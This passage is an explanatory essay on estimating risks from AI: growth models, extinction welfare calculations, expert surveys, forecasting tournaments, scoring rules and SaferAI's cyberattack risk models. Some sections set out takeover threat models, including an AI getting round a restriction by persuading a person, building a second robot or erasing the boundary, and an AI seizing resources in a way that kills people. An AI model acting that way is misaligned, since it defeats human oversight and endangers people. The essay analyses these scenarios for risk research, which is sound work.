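| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

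With the highest of these estimates, a gain of 9% per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, so changing one disputed input reverses the conclusion. Research effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

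Even if the product exceeded 1 today, it might not stay above 1. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the computing power that process needs to a tenth, the total falls by 45%. If AI cuts it to zero, the total falls by 50%, and progress stops until somebody improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. In an experiment they cite, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after the first few thousand dollars of spending, while the returns to human work fell much more slowly.

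Two of the nine economists discussed the model in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They describe their estimates as "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The model is compatible with both outcomes, but it shows which measurements would narrow the range. AI companies could publish what they spend on staff, experiments and AI labour, or give some research teams a better AI model than others and compare the teams' progress.

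This is close to what Cowen asked for, but it models the speed of AI progress rather than a catastrophe. Fast progress would leave people less time to put safeguards in place, which matters a great deal if the systems are misaligned but much less otherwise.

### Growth weighed against extinction

Economists have also included extinction in their models. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare futures that range from human extinction to enormous wealth, and evaluate them by the welfare of a representative person. They find that even a low probability of extinction justifies large investments in AI safety. In some cases, the representative person would prefer that nobody develop the technology.

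A much simpler calculation shows what drives results of this kind. Suppose that AI kills everyone with probability p and otherwise makes everyone ten times richer. Let c be a person's consumption compared with today, so that c = 1 now, and let the value of her life be

$$u(c) = 6 + \frac{c^{\,1-\theta} - 1}{1-\theta}.$$

The 6 means that she values a year of life at six times what she consumes in it. The number θ describes how quickly additional wealth loses value for her. At θ = 1, the fraction becomes the natural logarithm of c and each doubling of wealth is worth as much as the last, while at higher values each doubling is worth less than the one before. If death is valued at zero, she should accept the gamble only if (1 − p) × u(10) is greater than u(1), which is 6.

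| θ | Highest acceptable risk for ten times the wealth | Highest acceptable risk for unlimited wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | anything below 100% |
| 2 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 8% | 8% |

At θ = 2, no amount of wealth can compensate for a risk of more than one in seven, because someone already comfortable gains little from becoming richer. At θ = 1, a large enough fortune would justify almost any risk. The acceptable risk therefore depends more on θ, which is not a fact about AI, than on whether AI makes people ten times or a thousand times richer. It also rises if AI would cure diseases and lengthen lives, and probably falls if the lives of future generations count.

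The calculation helps people decide how much risk of extinction would be worth taking, but they have to estimate the actual probability of extinction, p, some other way.

A model can derive extinction instead of assuming its probability, but the conclusion may be built into the model's assumptions. In one reply to Cowen, a blogger took a textbook model of a market and gave one trader, a superintelligent AI, the option of killing the other traders and taking their goods. Nothing in the model penalises this or makes it likely to fail, and having more goods never makes the AI worse off, so killing everyone is always among its best choices. The blogger admitted that this felt almost like cheating, but hoped that sceptics would have to say which assumption they rejected. Sceptics could answer that the AI might be unable to kill everyone, that its designers might have given it a goal that rules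 this out, or that it might gain more from what living people would go on to produce.

### What a model of extinction would have to contain

It is easy to get a result from a model by leaving things out, so it would help to know what a model must include. *Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) begins with a story in which Alice has built a rocket and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because it points directly at the Moon, which will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. They decide to settle the matter with a model.

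The model can be useful without being accurate, but it has to include the rocket's direction, the Moon's movement and the flight time, because Bob's argument is about those things. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot help them, however precise it is in other ways. The model also has to include the Moon's size, which is easier to overlook. The Moon moves at about one kilometre a second and its radius is about 1,700 kilometres, so a rocket aimed at its centre would have to arrive within about half an hour to hit it. This rough calculation ignores gravity, but it is enough to show that Bob's argument is sound for any rocket that takes days.

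Kovarik and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They consider a typical argument for this hypothesis without saying whether the hypothesis is true. The argument is that people cannot specify their values perfectly, an AI with an imperfect goal has reason to take apart its surroundings for resources, humans depend on those surroundings, and a sufficiently powerful AI can get around any restriction. Each step requires the model to have a certain feature.

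| Step in the argument | What the model needs | Example of a model that fails |
|---|---|---|
| People specify their values imperfectly | Things people care about, such as happiness, are not basic building blocks | The AI has two buttons, "help" and "harm" |
| Almost anything can serve as a resource | The AI can change or dismantle nearly everything | A virtual conference venue full of objects that nobody can alter |
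| Taking resources to the extreme kills people | Some outcomes represent human extinction | A perfect simulation of a distant part of the universe without people |
| The AI can get round restrictions | At least one way to do so | A world where restrictions work by assumption |

To illustrate the last row, Kovarik and colleagues imagine researchers who draw a chalk circle around a powerful robot and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a person to act on its behalf, build a second robot outside the circle, rub out the chalk, or find a trick nobody had thought of. A model needs to allow at least one of these routes. They add that the model's builder must have tried to represent reality, instead of choosing assumptions for convenience.

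Kovarik and colleagues then ask whether an outstanding team of experts could solve such a model, which means finding the AI's best or nearly best strategy for each goal of interest and proving that it is one. This is possible for toy problems, simple Markov decision processes and some forms of poker, but not for the real world, which meets every other condition. Each of those conditions makes a model harder to solve, because the modeller has to represent people in terms of smaller parts, let the AI rearrange those parts, and include other agents or loopholes that respond to what the AI does. None of the examples that Kovarik and colleagues check against the other conditions can be solved in this sense.

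"Extinction Risk from AI: Invisible to Science?" argues that making a model both informative and solvable looks exceedingly difficult, though it does not prove that this is impossible. It also argues that learning from experiments instead might require people to build the very systems they are worried about. If both are true, researchers using current scientific methods would have trouble telling whether extinction from AI is a real danger.

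The power-seeking theorems are a test of this pessimism. Turner and colleagues use symmetry to show what most optimal agents have in common, without working out what any one of them would do in a complicated environment. This makes the result more general but less detailed. Their theorem concerns whether an agent avoids an end state, and none of its assumptions involve people, so it can't show whether anyone would die as a result.

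The hypothesis is about goals that an AI pursues to the extreme. Kovarik and colleagues assume that the AI has unlimited power to pursue its goal, and they take no position on whether any real system could have such power. Even a proof of the hypothesis would therefore not show how much power is dangerous, or whether anybody is likely to build a system with that much.

One proposal is to divide the problem into independent parts that are simple enough to model separately, such as the speed of self-improvement and the effect of training on a system's goals. But these parts may not be independent. If AI improves very quickly, for example, developers will have less time to find and correct bad goals, so the probability that they fail depends on the speed of improvement.

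## How reliable is expert judgement?

Formal models need inputs that nobody can measure, such as the probability of extinction in the economists' calculation. Researchers usually get these inputs by asking experts, whose answers to the same question about AI can differ by a factor of a hundred. The result depends heavily on how researchers choose the experts, question them and combine their answers. Expert elicitation means following a set procedure for these steps.

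### Asking in rounds

The best-known procedure is RAND's Delphi. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) described a version with four questionnaires. Suppose eight engineers each estimate when a technology will arrive, and the middle half of their answers falls between 2035 and 2050. The organiser sends everyone this range. An engineer who said 2090 can defend her answer or change it, and the others read her reasons before they answer again. Nobody knows who gave which answer, so a junior engineer can contradict a famous one without embarrassment.

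RAND, which invented the Delphi method, later published a severe criticism of it. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) compared Delphi with the usual standards for designing questionnaires, choosing samples and interpreting results. He called it "an unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique" and wanted researchers to stop using it until experiments had shown that it worked.

When the experts' answers move closer together, an organiser cannot easily tell why. The engineer who answered 2090 may have heard a good argument, or she may have seen that she was alone and given in. Anonymity protects her from a domineering colleague, but she can still see the majority's answer in the feedback. An organiser could separate the two explanations by giving some groups false feedback and checking whether their answers move towards it.

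Researchers in Australia later developed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first works alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. The experts then see one another's answers and talk, mainly to share evidence and check whether they understood the question in the same way. Each then privately gives a second estimate, and the organiser averages these. The experts don't have to agree, so a wide spread of final estimates is acceptable.

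### Giving more weight to experts who know their limits

Delphi and IDEA usually count every expert equally. Roger Cooke, who had checked the Reactor Safety Study against operating experience, devised a method that weights them unequally. The experts answer test questions from their own field whose answers the organiser already knows. For each quantity, an expert gives a low value that she thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a high value that she thinks has a 5% chance of being too low.

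These three values divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert judges her own uncertainty well, the true answers should fall into the bands about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that an expert with perfect calibration would do at least this badly by chance. With N test questions, expected shares p and observed shares s, it is approximately

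$$C = P\Big(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln \frac{s_i}{p_i}\Big),$$

where χ² with a subscript 3 is a standard statistical distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom).

Suppose two experts each answer 20 test questions. Anna's four bands contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers, exactly as expected, so she scores 1. Ben's contain 4, 6, 6 and 4. Eight of the 20 true answers lie outside his ranges, instead of the expected two, so he scores 0.006.

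An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the organiser can exclude anyone whose calibration falls below a chosen limit. Even if Ben's ranges were three times as informative as Anna's, she would have more than 50 times his weight.

This partly answers Sackman, because it tests each expert before relying on her. But it only helps if experts who do well on the test questions also do well on the real one. A reactor engineer can answer test questions about valves and then estimate the failure rate of a new valve. An organiser asking about extinction from AI would have to test experts on something else, such as next year's benchmark results.

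### What thousands of AI researchers say

In most surveys of AI experts, researchers send out a questionnaire once and report the median or average answer. The median estimate in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) was a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2075.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the largest series of surveys, with four so far of people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey, which had 352 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778. The latest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026 and reports answers from December 2024.

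AI Impacts asks about the arrival of human-level AI in two ways. It asks respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when machines will be able to take over every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but respondents put it many decades later.

| Survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation | Gap |
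|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The blogger thezvi's *AI Impacts Survey* describes the 2023 results as "a very large survey full of contradictions". *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio.hu, 2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, says the researchers do not know why the dates for tasks and occupations are so far apart, though the different definitions may explain part of the gap. Perhaps people asked about tasks imagine an intelligent machine, while people asked about occupations imagine a robot that can do physical work such as plumbing. Either date could be wrong by several decades.

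The questions about extinction have a similar problem. AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses four versions from 2023. Three had a median answer of 5%, and the other had a median of 10%. That version asked only about extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, caused by people's inability to control AI. This is just one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than AI causing the outcome in any way at all.

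In the latest survey, the median answer to the general question was 10% and the average was 18.3%. On the three versions combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The median had doubled since 2023, but that doesn't necessarily mean most people had become more worried. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

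Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how AI Impacts asks about extinction. A respondent who has never thought about extinction still has to give a percentage, and she may write 5% to mean "unlikely". AI Impacts could test this by asking some respondents for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of a percentage.

Survey results also depend on who responds. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people to its latest survey, and about one in ten replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have said 1%, the average for the whole group would be about 2.7% instead of 18.3%. This is an extreme case, and AI Impacts found in 2023 that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. But it could compare groups only by things it knew about everyone it had invited, which did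 not include their opinions on extinction. AI Impacts also thinks the latest survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the places it draws names from.

A larger sample does not solve these problems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters may share the same biases. If each person's typical error is σ and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the typical error of the average of n people is

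$$\sigma \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging the estimates of ten people reduces the error to 61% of one person's, and averaging 1,580 only reduces it to 55%. The extra 1,570 people help very little because averaging removes only the errors that people do not share.

The surveys are a good record of what AI researchers believe. They show that more than a few eccentrics take extinction seriously, though it is not most researchers' main worry. According to Portfolio.hu, 83% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question.

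### Experts and superforecasters

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants had months to study and debate the questions. They included AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

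| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate was eight times the superforecasters', and at least three quarters of the superforecasters gave estimates below the experts' median. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. In a follow-up study, people who disagreed worked through their reasons together. The study traced much of their disagreement to basic differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

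Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants gave and found no special knowledge or quantitative models behind the estimates. One participant suggested that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, and accidentally wipe out humanity. If Narayanan and Kapoor had to choose, they would trust the superforecasters more, because specialists have tended to do worse than trained forecasters in past research. That research mostly concerned questions such as elections and wars, where forecasters had many earlier cases to learn from. On AI, the specialists' knowledge of the technology may help them more than it did on those questions, or their enthusiasm for it may mislead them.

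FRI could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. The idea is that careful people who cannot communicate can best predict each other's answers by looking for the true one. In tests on questions such as the effects of COVID policies, this method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. But now that FRI has published the median forecasts, a participant in a new tournament could score well by repeating 3% or 0.38%, whatever she believes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore warn that future estimates may converge without any new evidence.

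They also argue that selection pushes estimates up. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. This is plausible, but they deliberately leave out reasons the estimates might be too low. For example, someone whose salary depends on AI has a motive to believe it is safe. Correcting the estimates requires considering both kinds of bias, and nobody has measured either well enough to say which is larger.

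FRI now runs a standing panel of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters and the public. In 2025 the median expert expected that AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. The experts disagreed widely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

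In spring 2026 the panel also estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of an article on the results, calls the panel the best attempt its writer knows of. It says nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, but it probably won't, although the odds are still disturbingly high. The panel's members also make many short-term predictions, so FRI can find out which members are accurate about AI in general, but not which are accurate about catastrophe.

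### A Delphi study of 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, applied the Delphi method to AI, with 272 experts and three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies carried on as before. Dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to deceive people or copy itself, had the highest estimated chance, at 21.5%.

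These figures sound much worse than the extinction estimates, partly because the threshold is far lower. A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to institutions. The financial threshold is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and that experts may have had different kinds in mind.

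The estimates also don't tell a reader how likely any catastrophe is. If 18 risks had a 10% chance each, the other six had 5% each, and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \times 0.95^{6} = 0.89.$$

If instead the same few disasters would count under many headings, the total could be little more than 21.5%, the figure for the largest single risk. This reading is probably closer to what the experts meant, because the categories overlap heavily. For example, a system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

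Saeri and colleagues give a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for the top risk. The interval reflects uncertainty in the panel's average, so it would shrink if more experts took part, even if all of them were wrong. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The study is therefore more useful for ranking risks than for measuring them. Even with practical precautions, the experts still put five risks above 10%, including power centralisation and unemployment, which gives policymakers a reason to look at those five first.

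### Language models as experts

A three-round Delphi study usually takes three or four months, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. The NRC's 1990 study of five nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tried replacing the experts with language models. They gave each copy of a model a different professional persona, collected estimates and reasons, had another copy summarise them anonymously, and asked for revised estimates.

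Researchers could not check the models' answers to questions with no known answer, so they tested the models on similar questions with known answers. In one test, they showed a panel of models how well a set of AI agents had done on a cybersecurity benchmark, left one agent out, and asked for its success rate. For two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true results was between 0.91 and 0.98 on three benchmarks, with an average error of about five percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

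Lorenz and Fritz then hid the names of the agents and the benchmark. On two of the benchmarks, the correlation fell from above 0.9 to below zero. This is a good sign, because it suggests the models had been using that information to make their estimates. The models did worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn readers not to treat the ranges as calibrated.

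The models also agreed with human panels on most quantities in three earlier studies, two on cyberattacks and one on rising sea levels. They differed most from the human panels on long-range forecasts and open-ended counts, where every panel was least certain. On one question about ransomware, the models' written reasons showed that the wording was ambiguous. Lorenz and Fritz reworded it and ran the panel again, which would have been expensive with people.

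The main benefit is probably that a researcher can easily repeat the exercise, changing one assumption to see which estimates move. But five personas of one model share the same training, so their errors are likely to be highly correlated, and averaging their estimates will not help much. Predicting one agent's score from the scores of similar agents is also much easier than predicting something with no precedent.

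### How to score a forecast

A forecaster with good calibration may still be useless. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration and tells nobody when to take an umbrella. Scoring rules reward calibration and informativeness together. Let f be the forecast probability, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = (f - o)^2, \qquad \text{log score} = \begin{cases} \ln f & \text{if it happens} \\ \ln(1-f) & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

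Lower Brier scores and higher log scores are better. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain gets a Brier score of 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry. Her log scores in those cases are −1.20 and −0.36.

Both rules reward honesty. If a forecaster believes that the probability is p but reports f, she expects a Brier score of

$$(f-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is lowest when she reports exactly what she believes. The two rules differ most on rare events. If something happens to which one forecaster gave 1% and another gave one in a million, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 1.00, almost the same. Their log scores are −4.6 and −13.8, so the log score punishes the second forecaster much more.

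*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a small set of forecasts about AI that could be checked against results. Before testing whether AI agents could write an acceptable research paper, 12 of its authors estimated the chance of success. Two said 10% or less, five said 20–30%, four said 40–60%, and one said 95%. The scientists whose research questions the agents had worked on then rejected both results. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 25% gets 0.06 for each failure and a forecast of 95% gets 0.90. This counts against the most confident author, but two related trials are far too few to rank the other 11.

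The 2022 tournament offers a larger test, because some of its shorter-term questions now have answers. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at about 2%, and the experts at about 9%. Both groups also underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks. But across all the questions FRI scored in 2025, on AI and other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Their short-term scores therefore gave little reason to prefer either group's estimate of the chance of extinction, although the two estimates differed by a factor of eight.

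The direction of the errors in the AI forecasts matters somewhat. A superforecaster who gave extinction a low probability because she expected slow progress should probably raise her estimate. If she gave it a low probability because she expected people to keep control, the Olympiad result gives her little reason to change her estimate.

Questions that are easy to score may also be less important. More than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecast, but only because the question defines parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A machine could pass these exams without being able to do most jobs.

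### Would anyone notice if forecasters exaggerated rare risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger claim that if a forecaster systematically overestimates rare events, scoring her record will never reveal it. In their thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does the same, except that he never reports less than 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they answer different sets of questions. How many questions would each have to answer before F had a 95% chance of a better score?

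They put the answer at around a hundred million for the log score and a trillion for the Brier score. A recalculation gives somewhat larger numbers. F's average advantage on the log score is only about 0.000025 per question, because he and G differ on just one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. The variance of each forecaster's log score is 0.25, mostly from luck in which events happen. The required number is therefore

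$$N = \frac{2 \times 1.645^2 \times 0.25}{0.000025^2} \approx 2 \text{ billion},$$

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 95%. The same method gives about 2 trillion for the Brier score. On their own assumptions, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody could ever detect G's fault.

But the assumptions make detection unnecessarily hard. If F and G answer the same questions, they give identical forecasts on 99% of them, so good or bad luck on those questions affects both equally and cancels out. The variance of the difference between their scores is then about 0.000025, instead of 0.5, and the number of questions falls to

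$$N = \frac{1.645^2 \times 0.000025}{0.000025^2} \approx 110{,}000.$$

Almost all of these questions are still wasted, because F and G can differ only on those where G's forecast is 1%. An evaluator can pick out those questions without knowing any true probabilities, and about 1,100 of them are enough.

| How F and G are compared | Questions needed, log score | Questions needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
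| Each answers different questions | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Both answer the same questions | 110,000 | 81,000 |
| Both answer only questions where G says 1% | 1,100 | 810 |

These figures treat the total scores as normally distributed. This approximation is slightly too generous when only a few rare events happen, and correcting for it raises the figures in the last two rows by about a quarter. The figures still change more than a millionfold from the top of the table to the bottom. At the bottom, the test amounts to counting how many events happen. If G gives a probability of 1% on 1,100 questions, about 11 of the events would happen if G were right, but only five or six will.

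Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million. If she did this on 300 independent questions, about three of the events should happen by her own figures, and the chance of none happening would be

$$0.99^{300} = 0.05.$$

In reality, almost certainly none of the events would happen, which would be fairly strong evidence that the forecaster's 1% estimate was too high. Her overall record might still look excellent if most of her forecasts were on everyday questions, so the evaluator has to score the rare ones separately.

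Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the log score gives uncertain forecasters a reason to exaggerate, because the penalty is infinite for giving zero probability to something that happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true probability of a disaster is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. They write that the rational choice is to report the higher end of her range, but a note to the same essay correctly gives the best report as the average, which is about 0.5%. That is far above the lower figure, but it is not an exaggeration, because if she faced many disasters like this, about one in 200 would happen.

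Much of their objection still holds after these corrections. A thousand questions about rare events is a lot for one person to answer carefully, and the outcomes have to be largely independent. Fifty questions about whether particular banks will fail in a given month would be more like one question, because a single financial crisis could decide them all. Overestimates of rare risks can therefore be detected in principle, but they are hard to detect from the usual forecasting records, which mix a few rare events with many ordinary ones.

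The harder problem is finding a reference class. If there were 100 independent questions comparable to extinction from AI, and none of the events happened, the result would favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by about 14 to one. Nobody has 100 such questions. Researchers could test both groups on other rare events, such as bank failures and volcanic eruptions, but they would still have to show that people who forecast those well also forecast extinction well.

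## How are probabilities put on a chain of events that has never happened?

A risk model is a causal chain from a hazard to a harm, with a probability for each step. Splitting the chain into steps helps because experts who disagree about extinction may still agree on smaller questions, such as how often a criminal who breaks into a company's network goes unnoticed. The hazard might be an AI system that can write malicious software. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, stress that such a system's test scores measure only the hazard. For harm to follow, someone has to use the system against a target, and the target's defences have to fail. Developers of the most advanced AI models are expected to do risk modelling under the European Union's code of practice, which does not specify a method.

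### SaferAI's method, step by step

SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, has published one of the most detailed methods. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply how often someone starts the chain of events by the probability that it runs to its end and by the harm if it does.

They first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a kind of attack. Their lists for cyberattacks gave 560 combinations. They removed implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking a well-guarded military target, and favoured those that had been common in the past. As an invented example, suppose the scenario is criminals who break into companies, lock their files and demand a ransom.

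The next task is to break the scenario into steps. The criminals must get in, go unnoticed until they have locked the files, and get paid. Small steps are easier to estimate and show where defenders could stop the attack. But an expert estimating the chance of "getting in" can allow for every route she knows, while a narrower step makes her picture a particular route. If her colleagues picture different routes, multiplying the experts' estimates may give the probability of an attack that nobody could carry out.

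The modellers then estimate the risk without AI, using incident reports and past frequencies. In the example, criminals make 200 attempts a year. They have a 20% chance of getting in, then a 25% chance of going unnoticed, then a 40% chance of being paid, so 2% of attempts succeed. If each success does $6 million of damage, the expected damage is

$$200 \times 0.02 \times \$6\text{ million} = \$24\text{ million a year}.$$

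Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, to test whether he would notice. He objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of records to check the figures against.

To add the effect of AI, the modellers link each step to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and rank its tasks by difficulty. For about five of these tasks, they ask experts to suppose that the attackers have an AI model that can reliably solve that task but none harder. Following the IDEA protocol, the experts then estimate the attackers' chance of getting in, giving a range as well as a best guess. The answers give a curve relating test results to probabilities, which the modellers can use for a new AI model without questioning the experts again. A single risk model can take the experts up to a month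 of part-time work.

Suppose they conclude that an AI model at a certain level would raise the number of attempts to 300 and the chance of getting in to 30%. The chance of success becomes 3%, and the expected damage is

$$300 \times 0.03 \times \$6\text{ million} = \$54\text{ million a year}.$$

The damage more than doubles, although neither input rose by more than half.

### From single figures to ranges

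The last step is to combine the experts' ranges. Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. This produces a spread of possible results instead of one figure.

The example is small enough to work out without a computer. Suppose each input has three equally likely values:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
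|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $6 million | $18 million |

If the inputs are independent, there are 27 equally likely combinations. The median total is still $54 million, but the average is $163 million. The worst combination, in which all three inputs are high, gives almost $1.5 billion and accounts for a third of the average.

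The average therefore depends heavily on the upper end of each range, which is usually where experts know least. If the highest damage per success were $60 million instead of $18 million, the median would not change, but the average would rise to $426 million. The average is the figure that matters to an insurer or government that must bear the losses.

Smooth distributions soften this effect without removing it. For quantities with no natural maximum, such as damage, Murray and colleagues fit a distribution to each expert's range, with a mean of

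$$\frac{a + 4m + b}{6},$$

where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. With values of 2, 6 and 18, the mean is 7.3. Raising the highest value to 60 nearly doubles it, to 14.3.

They warn that their ranges cover only uncertainty about the average attack, not the variation between attacks. If a few attacks do most of the damage, the method will probably underestimate the total, so they recommend modelling extreme cases separately.

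They also leave out the link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although easier attacks would presumably attract more criminals. If those two inputs in the table above are always low, middle or high together, the average rises from $163 million to $263 million, even though every range stays the same.

A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It estimated that the best AI systems at the time increased the total risk for seven of them. The increase seemed to come from more attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success and greater damage, in proportions that varied by attack.

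A panel of nine human experts assessed only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, language models playing experts estimated the effect of AI, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. On the scenario both groups assessed, the language models predicted a lower total risk than the people did, and the gap grew as the benchmark task got harder. The human experts disagreed with each other much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%.

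Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They published the numbers so that experts could pinpoint their disagreements, for example over the number of attackers.

### What a Bayesian network adds

SaferAI's modellers combine their steps in a Bayesian network. Each node is an uncertain fact, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the probability of the second. The network can represent a cause shared by several steps more easily than an ordinary fault tree can.

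Suppose one company in five is careless about security. Careless companies are easier for criminals to break into and slower to notice an intruder.

| | Careless companies (20%) | Careful companies (80%) | All companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals get in | 70% | 20% | 30% |
| Companies fail to notice an intruder | 65% | 15% | 25% |
| Both | 45.5% | 3% | 11.5% |

The true probability of both events is 11.5%. Someone who knew only the overall figures and assumed independence would multiply 30% by 25% and get 7.5%. With a 40% chance of payment, the true success rate is 4.6% of attempts instead of 3%, and the expected damage is $83 million a year instead of $54 million.

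Criminals have a 38% chance of going unnoticed at companies they have already got into, but an expert who pictures an ordinary company will say 25%. The multiple-stage fallacy comes from this mistake. In the network, the node for carelessness corrects for this error.

Assuming independence can also make a risk look too high. Suppose the criminals have two ways in, each with a 30% chance of working. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 51%. If carelessness affects both as it does in the table, the chance is 47%, because both tend to work on the same companies. So assuming independence understates the risk when attackers need every step to succeed and overstates it when any one of several routes is enough.

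The other advantage is that evidence about one part of the network updates the estimates elsewhere, following Bayes' rule. For example, learning that criminals have got into a company raises the probability that it is careless from 20% to 47%, and also raises the probability that it fails to notice them.

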